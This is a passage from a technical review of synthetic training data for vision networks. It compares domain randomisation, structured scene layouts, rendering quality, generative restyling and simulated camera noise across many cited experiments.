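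Removing the noise made almost no difference, although Tobin and colleagues found that a little noise helped training to converge. This is weak evidence about sensor noise in general, because the added noise was generic and didn't imitate the webcam's, and shrinking the real images to 224 by 224 pixels had probably averaged away much of their noise.

Textures mattered much more. With the number of training images fixed at 10,000, accuracy dropped clearly when those images shared fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. Each set came with its own lighting, however, so the experiment can't separate the effect of texture from that of lighting. With 1,000 sets, training on 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as training on 1,000 images, so thousands of new object positions added very little.

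The kind of texture may matter too. Ani, Basevi and Leonardis (2020), in *Quantifying the Use of Domain Randomization*, trained networks to locate a cracker box covered in ten kinds of random texture. Stripes, checks and zigzags gave lower errors than flat colours or gradients when the backgrounds were photographs of rooms, but there was no clear difference against a black background. Flat colours were the most popular choice in the papers they surveyed. They tested the networks only on renders of the box with its scanned texture, so this experiment alone can't establish whether zigzags are also best for real photographs.

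### Cars in front of random photographs

Tobin and colleagues' blocks had simple shapes and always sat on the same table. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a harder subject, the cars in KITTI's street photographs. Their generator placed up to 14 cars, chosen from 36 models, at random positions and angles in front of a random photograph. It covered each car with another random photograph and lit the scene with 1 to 12 lamps. It also added "flying distractors", loose shapes such as cones, arrows and trees, to teach the network to ignore irrelevant objects.

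Tremblay and colleagues compared these images with Virtual KITTI, a detailed computer-made copy of some of the scenes in KITTI. On 500 real images, Faster R-CNN, the best of three standard detectors, did slightly better after training on Virtual KITTI (79.7 AP against 78.1). The other two did better after training on the random scenes: R-FCN scored 71.5 against 64.6, and SSD 46.3 against 36.1. The random scenes did surprisingly well given that their cars were covered in unrelated photos, but there were 100,000 of these images and only about 2,500 in Virtual KITTI. They also stopped each training run when its score on the test images levelled off, which inflates all six scores.

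For the ablation, they used another version of Faster R-CNN and 50,000 images.

| Training | AP on real images |
|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 73.7 |
| One fixed light | 67.6 |
| No random textures on the cars | 69.0 |
| 4,000 textures instead of 8,000 | 71.5 |
| No random brightness, contrast, crops, flips, resizing or noise | 72.0 |
| No random brightness and contrast | 73.6 |

Leaving out the flying distractors lowered performance by only 1.1%, whereas removing the other objects had quadrupled the error in Tobin and colleagues' cluttered scenes. The random background photographs may explain the difference, since they already contained many irrelevant objects. Noise again looks unimportant, since removing it along with five other image changes lowered performance by 1.7 points.

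When Tremblay and colleagues also froze the early layers, which were pretrained on real photographs, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 78.1 to 66.4. Freezing made no difference in Ljungqvist and colleagues' experiment with game images. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that very varied images give the early layers something useful to learn, which would fit both results.

Further training on 6,000 real KITTI images raised the detector to 98.5 AP. This was 2.1% better than training on the real images alone and 1.6% better than starting from Virtual KITTI.

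Detectors trained on the random scenes had lower precision than those trained on Virtual KITTI at high recall, where a detector must also find the difficult cars. Tremblay and colleagues attributed this to the layouts, because cars floating at random never form a row of parked cars.

### Plausible layouts

A distant car may cover only a few pixels, and its position in a traffic lane is often the main clue that it is a car. Random placement teaches a network to ignore that clue. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, kept the clue by randomising the street first and then placing the cars to suit it.

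Their generator picks one of about 20 scenarios $s$, such as a rural two-lane road. It then draws global settings $g$, including the road's bends, the position of the sun and the camera angle. These determine a set of curves $c_i$ for the lanes, pavements and verges. Finally, the generator places each object $o_j$ on a suitable curve, with vehicles in the lanes, pedestrians on the pavements and houses at the side. The probability of a scene is

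$$p(s, g, c, o) = p(s)\; p(g \mid s)\; \prod_i p(c_i \mid g)\; \prod_j p(o_j \mid c_{i(j)}),$$

where $c_{i(j)}$ is the curve that carries object $j$. In ordinary domain randomisation, the last factor is just $p(o_j)$, so a car is as likely to be in the sky as on the road.

Prakash and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on several synthetic datasets and tested it on 7,500 real KITTI images at a strict IoU threshold of 0.7. KITTI's hard category includes small and heavily occluded cars.

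| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k, from *Grand Theft Auto V* | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Random placement | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured placement | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Structured scenes more than doubled the score on hard cars compared with random ones, but the two differed in more than placement. The structured scenes used ordinary car paint and 3D surroundings, while the random ones used photographs as textures and flat backgrounds. The score also fell when Prakash and colleagues replaced only the surroundings in the structured scenes with random flat images, which is better evidence that context itself helps.

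Variety still helped within these plausible streets. On a subset of 1,500 real images, a network trained on the full set of scenarios scored 52.5 on hard cars, compared with 46.0 for rural scenes alone, 47.7 for suburban and 51.9 for urban. Removing random colour saturation lowered the score most, so randomising appearance still helped even when the layouts were plausible.

A detector trained on 70,000 real photographs from BDD scored 45.6 on the same hard cars, less than the detector trained on structured renders. A detector trained on 6,000 photographs from KITTI, the dataset the test cars came from, scored 88.8, which was 36 points higher than the score with structured renders.

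### Small industrial parts

Industrial generators now often use the same compromise. SynthRender, by Araya-Martinez and colleagues, draws lighting, materials and positions from physically plausible choices, which they call guided domain randomisation. Their test set has 508 real images of 32 kinds of small part, photographed in sunlight, under studio lamps, on various surfaces and in coloured boxes. They trained each detector six times on synthetic images and averaged the scores.

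The baseline had random poses and background textures, white light and hand-made materials for the parts. Letting the parts drop under gravity helped more than both lighting changes combined, and removing gravity from the complete system reduced performance the most. For these parts, a plausible arrangement helped more than any single change in appearance, whereas for the cars random colour saturation had mattered more than the surroundings.

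One of the lighting changes was to draw the lamps' colours at random, which helped on all three industrial datasets that the researchers tried. The other made dim scenes more common than bright ones. If $u$ runs from 0 to 1 over the dataset, the light's strength is

$$E = E_{\max}\, u^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, half of the images get less than a quarter of the maximum light. Araya-Martinez and colleagues reasoned that making all light levels equally likely would produce too many overexposed images. Favouring dimmer light improved results on a set of car parts, added little on the 32 small parts, and didn't help on a third dataset.

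They got a further gain by giving the virtual camera the measured intrinsics (the focal length and image centre) of the camera that had taken the test photographs. This makes the simulation more accurate instead of more varied, and it is possible only when the developer knows which camera the finished system will use.

Finally, they replaced the hand-made materials with random ones. This was the only difference between the two detectors that had scored the same on synthetic images, and it raised mAP50 on real ones from 92.5 to 95.1. Nearly all of the improvement was in recall, which rose from 87.2% to 91.6%. Detection improved especially for shiny steel balls. The detector trained on hand-made steel seems to have learned the exact reflections in the renders, which don't match those on a real ball. Random materials also helped when the 3D models came from scans of real parts, raising mAP50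 from 86.6 to 92.8. The scanned surfaces included the lighting and shadows of the scanning session.

Random materials weren't enough by themselves, however. Without gravity and the other changes, they fell short of the complete system.

### Playing cards

A network can identify a screw by its shape alone, so the training images don't need to show its true material. Playing cards all have the same shape and differ only in their printed faces. The simulator in *Reading the Table* therefore had to preserve the faces, but it randomised almost everything around them.

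The task was to recognise 18 card designs through the fisheye cameras in a humanoid robot's eyes. The simulator moved four lamps by up to 2 m, gave them random colours, and covered the walls and floor with hundreds of coloured rectangles and ellipses. It also shifted the camera by up to 10 cm along each axis and chose its field of view at random between 90° and 135°, because the fisheye distortion was hard to model. For every randomised image, it also rendered a plain one with the same cards in the same slots.

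These pairs allow an unusually clean comparison. On 100 real images, a detector trained on the plain renders scored 0.514 mAP50, and one of the same type trained on the randomised renders scored 0.845. When a second network assigned the cards to zones on the board, the plain version missed 7.02 cards on average and the randomised version missed 1.61. The plain-render detector trained on only 80% of its images, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The researchers changed all the settings together, so it is unknown which ones were responsible.

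### When variation costs accuracy

In SynthRender, random materials also made the detector mistake rubber O-rings for washers with a similar outline more often, because it had learned to ignore the material that distinguishes them. Araya-Martinez and colleagues recommend random materials where light and surfaces vary, but suggest that carefully made materials may be better in a controlled setting where the material identifies the part.

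Randomisation can also destroy size as a cue. Several of the 32 parts have a near-twin that differs only in size, so the researchers kept the camera within realistic distances. They tested the detector on 51 real images that each showed one such part with nothing beside it for scale. It identified 41 correctly, whereas guessing between twins would get about half right. They credit the restricted camera distance and the natural resting positions for this. They didn't check by training a detector with a wide range of distances, but it would do worse if the steel-ball argument above is right.

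A range somewhat wider than reality can still help. *AffordSim* (2026) describes a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate, with the banana always starting within a 10 cm window. The robot-control model Pi 0.5 succeeded in 30% of attempts after training on simulated bananas in a window of the same size, 50% with a 20 cm window and 40% with a 30 cm window. Each percentage comes from only ten attempts, so the last two results differ by one attempt. The number of simulated demonstrations also rose with the window size, from 300 to 1,200 and then 2,700, and the last increase brought no visible benefit.

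The settings that most need wide ranges depend on the task. Lighting mattered most in Tremblay and colleagues' ablation, while colour saturation mattered most in Prakash and colleagues'. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports larger gains from varying camera position and table height than from varying background, lighting or clutter, probably because the robot has to place its gripper precisely. Varying all five together worked best. Randomising the background or camera position for every frame, instead of once per attempt, raised real-world success by roughly another 3 to 8%.

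### Where extra images stopped helping

Rendering more images takes only computing time, but in most of these experiments it stopped improving the results quite early. Tobin and colleagues saw improvement up to about 50,000 images, and a network already trained on real photographs gave fairly accurate results with as few as 5,000. For Tremblay and colleagues, scores levelled off at about 10,000 images with such pretraining and 50,000 without it.

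Prakash and colleagues measured how the limit depends on what the images contain. The table gives AP on hard KITTI cars.

| Training images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 20.6 | 23.2 | 24.0 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| Structured placement | 43.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 51.1 | 51.6 |

A thousand structured images beat 100,000 random ones by 18 points. No amount of rendering made up for the missing streets.

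Performance in SynthRender levelled off even earlier. Araya-Martinez and colleagues trained on 200 to 3,200 images, and the last increase raised mAP50 only from 94.9 to 95.1. Switching from hand-made to random materials had added 2.6 points without any extra images.

Using more synthetic images can coincide with worse results. In *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, Hutter-Mironovova (2026) trained detectors for seven kinds of fruit on 1,000 or 5,000 images from Isaac Sim. The larger set raised mAP50 from 0.626 to 0.656 on photographs of plastic fruit, but lowered it from 0.565 to 0.510 on photographs of real fruit against a different background. Training on just 50 real photographs of plastic fruit gave 0.978 and 0.748 on the same two tests. Training on 1,000 synthetic images before those 50 photographs gave 0.974 and 0.747, so adding the synthetic images had no measurable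 benefit.

Some of the drop from 0.565 to 0.510 could be chance, since each detector has only one reported score on 100 test images, but the 4,000 extra renders show no clear benefit. Tao and Choi warn that more images may not narrow the gap if they repeat the same assumptions about lighting, materials and backgrounds. Hutter-Mironovova's simulator varied the lighting, the camera (slightly), and the number, position and overlap of the fruit. Its list of randomised settings doesn't include the fruit's surface or the background, which are what changed between the two tests.

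## Whether realism helps more than variety

A network trained on Tobin and colleagues' crude renders was good enough to guide a robot's gripper, so perhaps a simulator doesn't need accurate light or materials as long as its scenes vary enough. *BlendTorch* (Heindl, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) reports that detectors trained on heavily randomised, low-fidelity renders repeatedly beat detectors trained on real or photorealistic images in an industrial task. Tomáš Hodaň and colleagues got the opposite result in 2019. Their detector's mean average precision was up to 24% higher when trained on ray-traced images of household and industrial objects inside detailed indoor scenes than when trained on simple renders pasted onto photographs.

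Such results are hard to compare because realistic and random datasets usually differ in several ways at once. In domain randomisation notation, a more accurate renderer changes $R$, while more variety widens $p$, the distribution of scene settings. One could measure the value of accuracy by rendering the same scenes with a crude renderer and a good one, then training the same network on equal numbers of images from each. Measuring the value of variety would mean keeping the renderer and widening the range of scenes. Good renders take longer, so a developer would also want a comparison at equal rendering time.

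"Realistic" can also mean that the scenes resemble the place where the network will work. This kind of realism conflicts with variety because it narrows $p$. Accurate rendering limits variety only because each image takes longer to compute, so fewer can be made.

### The same scenes with better rendering

In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) isolated the effect of rendering quality fairly well. Their networks estimated the position and rotation of four simple shapes from a single image. They used the game engine Unity to render 30,000 images of each shape at each of eight quality levels. The camera and lights varied, but the colours stayed close to the real ones and no other objects were in view. The table gives the average error on 100 real photographs per shape.

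| Level | What the level adds | Sideways error (cm) | Depth error (cm) | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No directional lights | 4.37 | 12.46 | 13.0° |
| 2 | Directional lights | 1.44 | 3.44 | 4.6° |
| 3 | Low-quality shadows | 1.40 | 3.22 | 4.1° |
| 4 | Medium-quality shadows | 0.83 | 2.73 | 3.5° |
| 5 | Low-quality anti-aliasing | 0.70 | 2.67 | 3.3° |
| 6 | High-quality shadows | 0.63 | 2.50 | 3.3° |
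| 7 | High-quality anti-aliasing | 0.61 | 2.43 | 3.2° |
| 8 | Dithering | 0.53 | 2.38 | 3.1° |

Directional lights made by far the largest difference, probably because without them the faces of a cube look nearly the same. Crude shadows barely helped. Medium-quality shadows cut the sideways error by 41%, but Alghonaim and Johns seem to have switched to Unity's high-definition renderer at the same level, so the shadows may not account for the whole reduction.

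Anti-aliasing smooths the staircase edges that a simple renderer gives to slanted lines. Dithering adds slight noise to hide bands of colour, and it lowered the sideways error by another 13% even though it doesn't imitate any camera. The gains from these later steps are small compared with the spread of the errors, which was about as large as the average error, and Alghonaim and Johns used a single random seed throughout. The steady improvement from level to level is therefore more convincing than any one step.

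A high-quality (level 8) image took 27.2 milliseconds to render and a crude (level 1) image took 8.4, so three crude images took about as long as one high-quality image. When Alghonaim and Johns mixed the two kinds within a fixed total rendering time, the error dropped sharply once a quarter of the images were high-quality. Raising that share further had no consistent effect.

In a second experiment, the real photographs had unfamiliar backgrounds and clutter. Alghonaim and Johns rendered everything at high quality and changed only the variety. Training with both random textures and random extra objects worked best. Plain coloured backgrounds and backgrounds from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did worst. For estimating position, the extra objects mattered more than the textures.

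Good rendering helped when the scene was known but wasn't enough on its own when the scene was unknown. Alghonaim and Johns didn't test whether variety can replace rendering quality, which would require crude renders with random textures and clutter.

### Where better rendering stopped helping

Veeravasarapu, Rothkopf and Ramesh (2016), in *Model-driven Simulations for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had earlier found that rendering mattered much less. They generated 5,000 street scenes and rendered each one seven ways, then trained a segmentation network on each version and tested it on 475 real photographs from Cityscapes. The simplest version had only matte surfaces and no shadows. Another added glossy reflections, and the other five used path tracing with 10 to 130 random light paths per pixel.

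The glossy version did worse than the matte one, which also did badly, so Veeravasarapu and colleagues left glossy reflections out of the path-traced versions. The score for these versions changed little from 40 paths per pixel upwards.

This result agrees with the 2020 benchmark more than it first appears to. More paths per pixel reduce the grain left by random sampling but add no new lighting effects. The grain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so going from 40 to 130 reduces it by a factor of about 1.8. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether shadows matter, since every path-traced version had them. The network had also already trained on real photographs, which may have made it less dependent on the quality of the renders, whereas Alghonaim and Johns started from random weights.

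The network trained on images rendered with 40 paths per pixel reached an IoU of 42.1%, compared with 69.5% for one trained on real photographs. Using four times as many scenes raised the score only to 46.4%. Veeravasarapu and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the content of the scenes, because they had used generic buildings and textures from online collections, while Cityscapes shows European cities. The gap was widest near the outlines of objects. Rendered edges and shadows are sharper than those a real lens and sensor record, which is a fault in the simulated camera more than in the simulated light.

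*The Power of Light* (2026) separates the effects of light and background more carefully. It describes 18 sets of about 4,600 rendered images each, used to train detectors for eight kinds of component in a demonstration factory. One virtual camera pointed straight down, with only the floor as background. Adding the rest of the factory to the scene therefore changed the light reflected onto the parts but not the background. With weak, medium and strong lamps, this addition changed mAP on real photographs by 0, +0.7 and −5.3 points respectively.

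A second camera viewed the parts from the side. Adding a floor outside its view, so that light could bounce up onto the parts, raised the score by 5.1 points with weak lamps and lowered it by 1.0 with strong ones. When the factory behind the parts was also in view, the gains over the floor alone were 0, 8.7 and 15.6 points. The varied background probably accounts for most of these gains, since bounced light by itself never added more than 5.1 points. But glare affected the overhead camera, so bounced light may help more from the side than the overhead results suggest.

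### Realistic objects in random surroundings

For a single object, a developer can make some parts of the picture realistic and others random. *Generating Images with Physics-Based Rendering for an Industrial Object Detection Task* (Eversberg and Lambrecht, 2021) tried this with a grey turbine blade, using 5,000 renders per setting and 650 real photographs from a workstation.

Random photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, worked better as backgrounds than 43 photographs of the workstation, with an mAP50:95 of 0.642 against 0.612. For the blade's surface, realism did slightly better: hand-picked textures similar to the real one scored 0.653, compared with 0.644 for random materials, 0.642 for plain grey and 0.623 for random photographs wrapped around the blade. Lighting from panoramic photographs of real rooms scored 0.642, and the best setting with ordinary lamps scored 0.635.

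Eversberg and Lambrecht recommend realistic light and materials for the object, and random surroundings. The advice is plausible, but most of these differences are small and come from one random seed. The comparison of backgrounds also used only 43 workstation photographs against more than 118,000 other pictures, which may be why the workstation photographs did worse, although they scored slightly higher on mAP50.

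Eversberg and Lambrecht also describe Hodaň and colleagues' results in more detail, and the details make rendering quality look less important than the 24% figure does. Images that took 720 seconds each to render gave 6% better results than 15-second images on one dataset and no improvement on another. Placing the objects in a scene modelled on the test setting, instead of an unrelated one, improved results by up to 16%. But a partly realistic scene can work worse than no scene at all. Martin Rudorfer and colleagues dropped objects onto a plain black box in simulation and couldn't train a working pose network on the resulting images, but renders pasted onto random photographs worked much better.

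### Randomising light and materials with a learned renderer

Accurate rendering and variety conflict mainly because ray tracing is slow. Zakharov, Ambruș and colleagues (2022), in *Photo-realistic Neural Domain Randomization*, got around this by training a second network, RenderNet, to imitate a ray tracer. Their method, PNDR, makes an image as follows:

1. A simulator places 3D models in an empty room and records the position and orientation of the surface at each pixel.
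2. It draws a random colour, roughness and shininess for every object, and a random position for one lamp.
3. RenderNet predicts four images: the matte reflections $D$ and the glossy reflections $G$, each for light arriving straight from the lamp and for light that has bounced off other surfaces first.
4. The program combines them as

$$I = (D_{\text{direct}} + D_{\text{indirect}})\,C_D + (G_{\text{direct}} + G_{\text{indirect}})\,C_G,$$

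where $C_D$ and $C_G$ are the colours of the matte and glossy reflections, and then compresses the brightness range much as photographic film does.

This takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 4 seconds for the ray tracer, so training can use new lighting and materials at every step. Only the light behaves realistically. The colours are random and needn't match those of the real objects.

Zakharov and colleagues trained a network on the images to find objects and estimate their poses. They tested it on two sets of real photographs showing the same objects under very different lighting. The score rises as the estimated pose gets closer to the true one.

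| Training images | Original lighting | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| 272 real photographs, original lighting | 90.9 | 22.2 |
| 1,088 ray-traced images | 83.6 | 30.6 |
| 4,352 ray-traced images | 86.6 | 37.4 |
| PNDR, with RenderNet trained on 1,088 ray-traced images | 88.2 | 40.4 |

Training on PNDR images worked almost as well as training on real photographs under the original lighting, and much better when the lighting changed. The result isn't entirely zero-shot, because the renders used the same object arrangements as the real training photographs. In a harder test with different rooms, cameras and poses, training on real photographs scored 1.7, ray-traced images 19.7 and PNDR images 27.3. However, both simulated sets included extra renders with random poses, and the real set had no equivalent.

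RenderNet's pictures are slightly less accurate than the ray-traced ones it learned from, with a PSNR of about 26 decibels on new arrangements, so its advantage over ray tracing comes from variety. Zakharov and colleagues found support for this in an ablation, where keeping the lamp in one place lowered the score under the original lighting from 88.2 to 73.0, while leaving out bounced light lowered it only to 87.1. But they didn't compare PNDR with an equally varied stream of crude renders, so it is unclear how much its realistic shading contributed.

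### A microscope simulated from its optics

In some tasks a simulator can model nearly everything that affects the image. Saha, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network, PhaseNet, to measure aberrations, the distortions that a specimen or lens adds to the light passing through it (*Practical sensorless aberration estimation for 3D microscopy with deep learning*, 2020). PhaseNet takes a 3D image of a tiny bead, built from pictures at many focus depths, and outputs eleven numbers $a_i$, the strengths of standard distortion shapes $Z_i$ such as astigmatism and coma.

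For each training example, the simulator draws the eleven strengths at random between −0.075 and 0.075 micrometres and adds up the shapes to get the total distortion $\phi = \sum_i a_i Z_i$. It then computes the image of a single point of light:

$$h(x,y,z) = \left|\,\mathcal{F}\!\left[P(k)\; e^{2\pi i \phi(k)/\lambda}\; e^{-2\pi i z \sqrt{n_0^2/\lambda^2 - |k|^2}}\right]\right|^2.$$

Here $k$ is a position in the lens opening, $P$ is 1 inside the opening and 0 outside, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $n_0$ is the refractive index of the liquid between lens and sample, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The second exponential accounts for being out of focus by a distance $z$. A real bead is larger than a point, so the simulator blurs the result with a sphere of the bead's diameter. Finally, it adds Poisson noise to imitate the random arrival of photons, and Gaussian noise, the usual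 model for electronic noise.

Saha and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two microscopes, using that microscope's wavelength, lens opening and liquid. On the first, the median error was 0.025 micrometres on simulated images and 0.028 on 198 real ones, so there was almost no sim-to-real gap. The uncorrected distortions in the simulated test images had a median size of 0.15. On the second microscope, the error was 0.022 on simulated images, 0.025 on real images with the simpler distortions and 0.035 on real images with all eleven. ZOLA, a slower method that fits a physical model to each image, had lower errors on this microscope, at 0.012 and 0.019.

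The physics of a bead in a microscope is well understood, and there are no unknown backgrounds, materials or overlapping objects. Saha and colleagues mostly randomised the values the network had to predict, whereas a street scene has thousands of other properties that nobody can write down in one formula. They didn't train a network without noise or with the wrong lens settings, so it is unknown how much each part of the simulation mattered. They warn that the method may fail where the optical model doesn't suit the microscope.

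### Restyled and generated images

In their 2026 review of object detection, Hofmeijer and colleagues write that increasing variation is often more effective than increasing visual realism. Neither of the two studies they cite supports this very strongly. One of them, Tremblay and colleagues' experiment with cars, gave mixed results even though the random set was far larger than the realistic one.

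The other paper, *Synthetic Industrial Object Detection* (Araya-Martinez, Sanchis Reig and colleagues, 2025), started from varied renders and compared ways of bringing them closer to real images. Simple filters based on brightness or on an image's broad pattern of light and dark beat methods that used generative AI, and took far less time. But these filters keep the renders that most resemble real photographs, so they narrow the range of images. Their success is evidence against using slower generative methods to restyle images, but not really evidence that variety helps more than realism. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude more cautiously that closing the gap takes more than increasing realism or variation alone.

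Restyling uses a generative model to make a render look more like a photograph while keeping its labels. One such model, CycleGAN, learns to translate between two unmatched sets of pictures. In *Object Detection using Domain Randomization and Generative Adversarial Refinement of Synthetic Images* (2018), Camaro Nogues, Huie and Dasgupta trained CycleGAN on a few hundred unlabelled real photographs. A detector trained on both the original and the restyled renders scored above 0.95 mAP on electrical parts. In Zakharov and colleagues' comparison, however, a network trained on CycleGAN's output scored 43.8 under the original lighting, about half the score of one trained on plain ray-traced images.

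Diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, can replace the background without changing the object. Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026), in *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, used one to redraw each render, guided by its depth and edges, and then pasted the original car parts back in. Every training set had 200 images, and half the images in the restyled sets were unchanged renders.

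| Training images | mAP50:95 on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Random renders | 0.697 |
| Renders chosen for similar brightness | 0.720 |
| Renders chosen for a similar pattern of light and dark | 0.726 |
| Half restyled with CycleGAN | 0.658 |
| Half with diffusion backgrounds, random text prompts | 0.731 |
| Half with diffusion backgrounds, prompts describing the real site | 0.739 |

Describing the real site in the prompts added only 0.008, which could easily be chance because each score comes from a single training run. Most of the gain came with unrelated prompts, so new backgrounds seem to have helped whether or not they suited the factory. Even the full gain of 0.042 over random renders needs to be replicated.

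*From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Benkedadra, Saoudi and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences. On real photographs of construction sites, a detector trained on 3,000 real images scored 0.550 mAP50, one trained on 3,000 diffusion images scored 0.385, and one trained on 3,000 randomised Unity renders scored 0.045. But the diffusion model had redrawn the real training photographs from their outlines, so its images kept their layouts and hand-made labels. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of realistic appearance from that of realistic content. Replacing a tenth of the real training photographs with Unity renders gave the highest score, 0.627, compared with 0.579 for the same share of diffusion images.

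Images generated from text alone can look convincing individually but still make poor training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on real photographs recognise such images fairly easily, while classifiers trained on the generated images do poorly on real photographs. Images prompted with only a class name cover too little of the variation in real photographs. Using detailed captions from real data as prompts widens the coverage and improves transfer.

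The choice of generator can matter as much as whether the images are rendered or generated. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) compares training images for a network that traces thin protein filaments. Trained on images from a version of a diffusion model chosen with diagnostic tests, the network scored 0.67 on real recordings, about the same as with real training images and better than with images from a hand-built simulator. It scored 0.52 with images from the final version of the model from the same training run.

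## Adding camera noise and blur to rendered images

A renderer calculates almost exactly how much light reaches each pixel, while a real camera can only estimate it by counting a limited number of photons that arrive through an imperfect lens. Most renderers leave out both the lens's imperfections and the photon counting, but Saha and colleagues' microscope simulator imitates them.

### From light to an image file

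A digital camera makes a picture in roughly seven steps:

1. The lens spreads each point of light into a small spot, the point spread function (PSF). It also darkens the corners of the image and focuses different colours in slightly different places.
2. A mosaic of tiny filters lets each pixel measure only red, green or blue light.
3. Photons free electrons in the pixel. Their number is random, which causes shot noise. Heat frees some electrons too, even in darkness.
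4. The electronics turn the electrons into a voltage and amplify it, which adds read noise. Pixels also differ slightly in offset and sensitivity, and this fixed pattern stays the same from one picture to the next.
5. A converter rounds the voltage to a whole number (quantisation).
6. Software fills in the two colours missing at each pixel (demosaicing) and corrects the colours. It often removes noise and sharpens edges as well, and a tone curve brightens the darker parts.
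7. JPEG compression discards some fine detail.

A plain render usually has a tone curve and rounded pixel values, but no sensor noise, colour mosaic or compression. If it was made with a pinhole camera, it also has no lens blur. The grain in path-traced images can't replace sensor noise, because it doesn't depend on the number of photons.

To imitate a camera, a developer needs the linear image, in which pixel values are still proportional to the amount of light, and applies the blur first. *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* (2025) blurs the image before modelling saturation so that bright glints on the eye blur correctly. For example, if a glint on one pixel is 20 times as bright as the sensor can record, and the lens spreads it evenly over 25 pixels, each pixel receives 0.8 of the sensor's maximum. If the program clips the glint to the maximum before blurring, each pixel receives only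 0.04.

The noise comes next. If $\mu$ is the average number of electrons that a pixel would collect, its recorded value is

$$y = \text{round}\big(K\,(n + r)\big), \qquad n \sim \text{Poisson}(\mu), \quad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2),$$

where $n$ is the random electron count, $r$ is the read noise and $K$ is the number of grey levels per electron. The simulator can add a fixed pattern by drawing an offset and a gain for every pixel once per simulated camera. It then clips the values to the sensor's range and carries out steps 6 and 7.

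Many developers have access only to finished 8-bit images, such as screenshots from a game. They can roughly undo the tone curve, but they can't recover highlights that the renderer has clipped or dark shades that it has rounded to the same value. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026) compares linear and 8-bit renders for training detectors to find the flowers and pods of cowpea plants. With no real training images, detectors trained on linear renders generally transferred better. On photographs from one field, flower detection rose from 2.6 mAP50 with unprocessed 8-bit renders to 22.8 with linear renders and simulated camera effects, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the camera simulation. A detector trained on real photographs from another field scored higher than both, at 51.7.

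### How much noise a pixel has

The European Machine Vision Association, EMVA, gives the usual noise model in its *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (2021). Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the shot noise in a pixel with $\mu$ electrons has variance $\mu$. Read noise has the same variance $\sigma_r^2$ at any brightness. The two are independent, so their variances add:

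$$\sigma^2 = \mu + \sigma_r^2, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu + \sigma_r^2}},$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The table works this out for a read noise of 3 electrons.

| Average electrons | Noise (electrons) | SNR | Read noise's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 47% |
| 100 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.1% |

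Bright pixels have more noise in absolute terms but far less relative to their signal. Read noise matters only in the dark ones.

Rounding adds a further variance of 1/12 of a squared grey level. If an 8-bit sensor spreads 10,000 electrons over its 255 steps, each step is about 39 electrons and rounding adds about 11 electrons of noise, slightly more than all the other noise combined in the 100-electron pixel. With 10 bits, rounding adds about 3 electrons.

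A developer can measure $K$ and $\sigma_r$ by photographing an evenly lit surface twice at each of several exposures. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other cancels the fixed pattern, and half the variance of the difference is the random noise. Plotted against the average grey level $\mu_y$, this variance should follow a straight line:

$$\sigma_y^2 = K\,(\mu_y - \mu_{\text{dark}}) + K^2\sigma_r^2 + \tfrac{1}{12},$$

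where $\mu_{\text{dark}}$ is the average grey level with no light. The slope gives $K$, and the value at zero light then gives $\sigma_r$. An easier source is the noise model in DNG files, a common raw format, though *SNIC* (2025) uses its own calibration of each camera to get more accurate noise.

Many simulators replace the Poisson count with a normal distribution of the same variance. *ELVIS* (2025), a paper on finding objects in dark videos, describes this as adequate in bright light but inaccurate in low light. With an average of one electron, for example, a Poisson count is zero 37% of the time and never negative, while a normal distribution often gives negative values.

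### Noise on the finished picture

A simpler method is to add normally distributed noise of one strength to every pixel of the finished picture. Real noise varies in strength with brightness, but in good light the camera's tone curve removes most of that variation, so it is not the main objection to this method. For the sensor above, the noise measured in electrons is 22 times as strong at 9,000 electrons as at 10. A tone curve that raises each value (as a fraction of the maximum) to the power 1/2.2 is steep in the shadows and flat in the highlights, so on the finished 8-bit scale the noise is about 1.2 levels at 9,000 electrons, 1.5 at 100 and 2.2 at 10. The curve nearly evens out the shot noise but amplifies read noise in the shadows, so the difference in noise between dark and bright areas grows as the light gets dimmer.

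Demosaicing causes a larger mismatch. If the software fills in a missing green value by averaging four neighbours, the new value has only half their noise and shares their errors. The noise in the finished image therefore forms small blotches, whereas generic noise is independent from pixel to pixel. This affects any network that averages over neighbouring pixels, because averaging 16 independent values cuts the noise to a quarter, but averaging 16 values with similar errors cuts it much less. EMVA's noise model assumes independent pixels, and the standard does not allow its use after demosaicing, denoising or sharpening.

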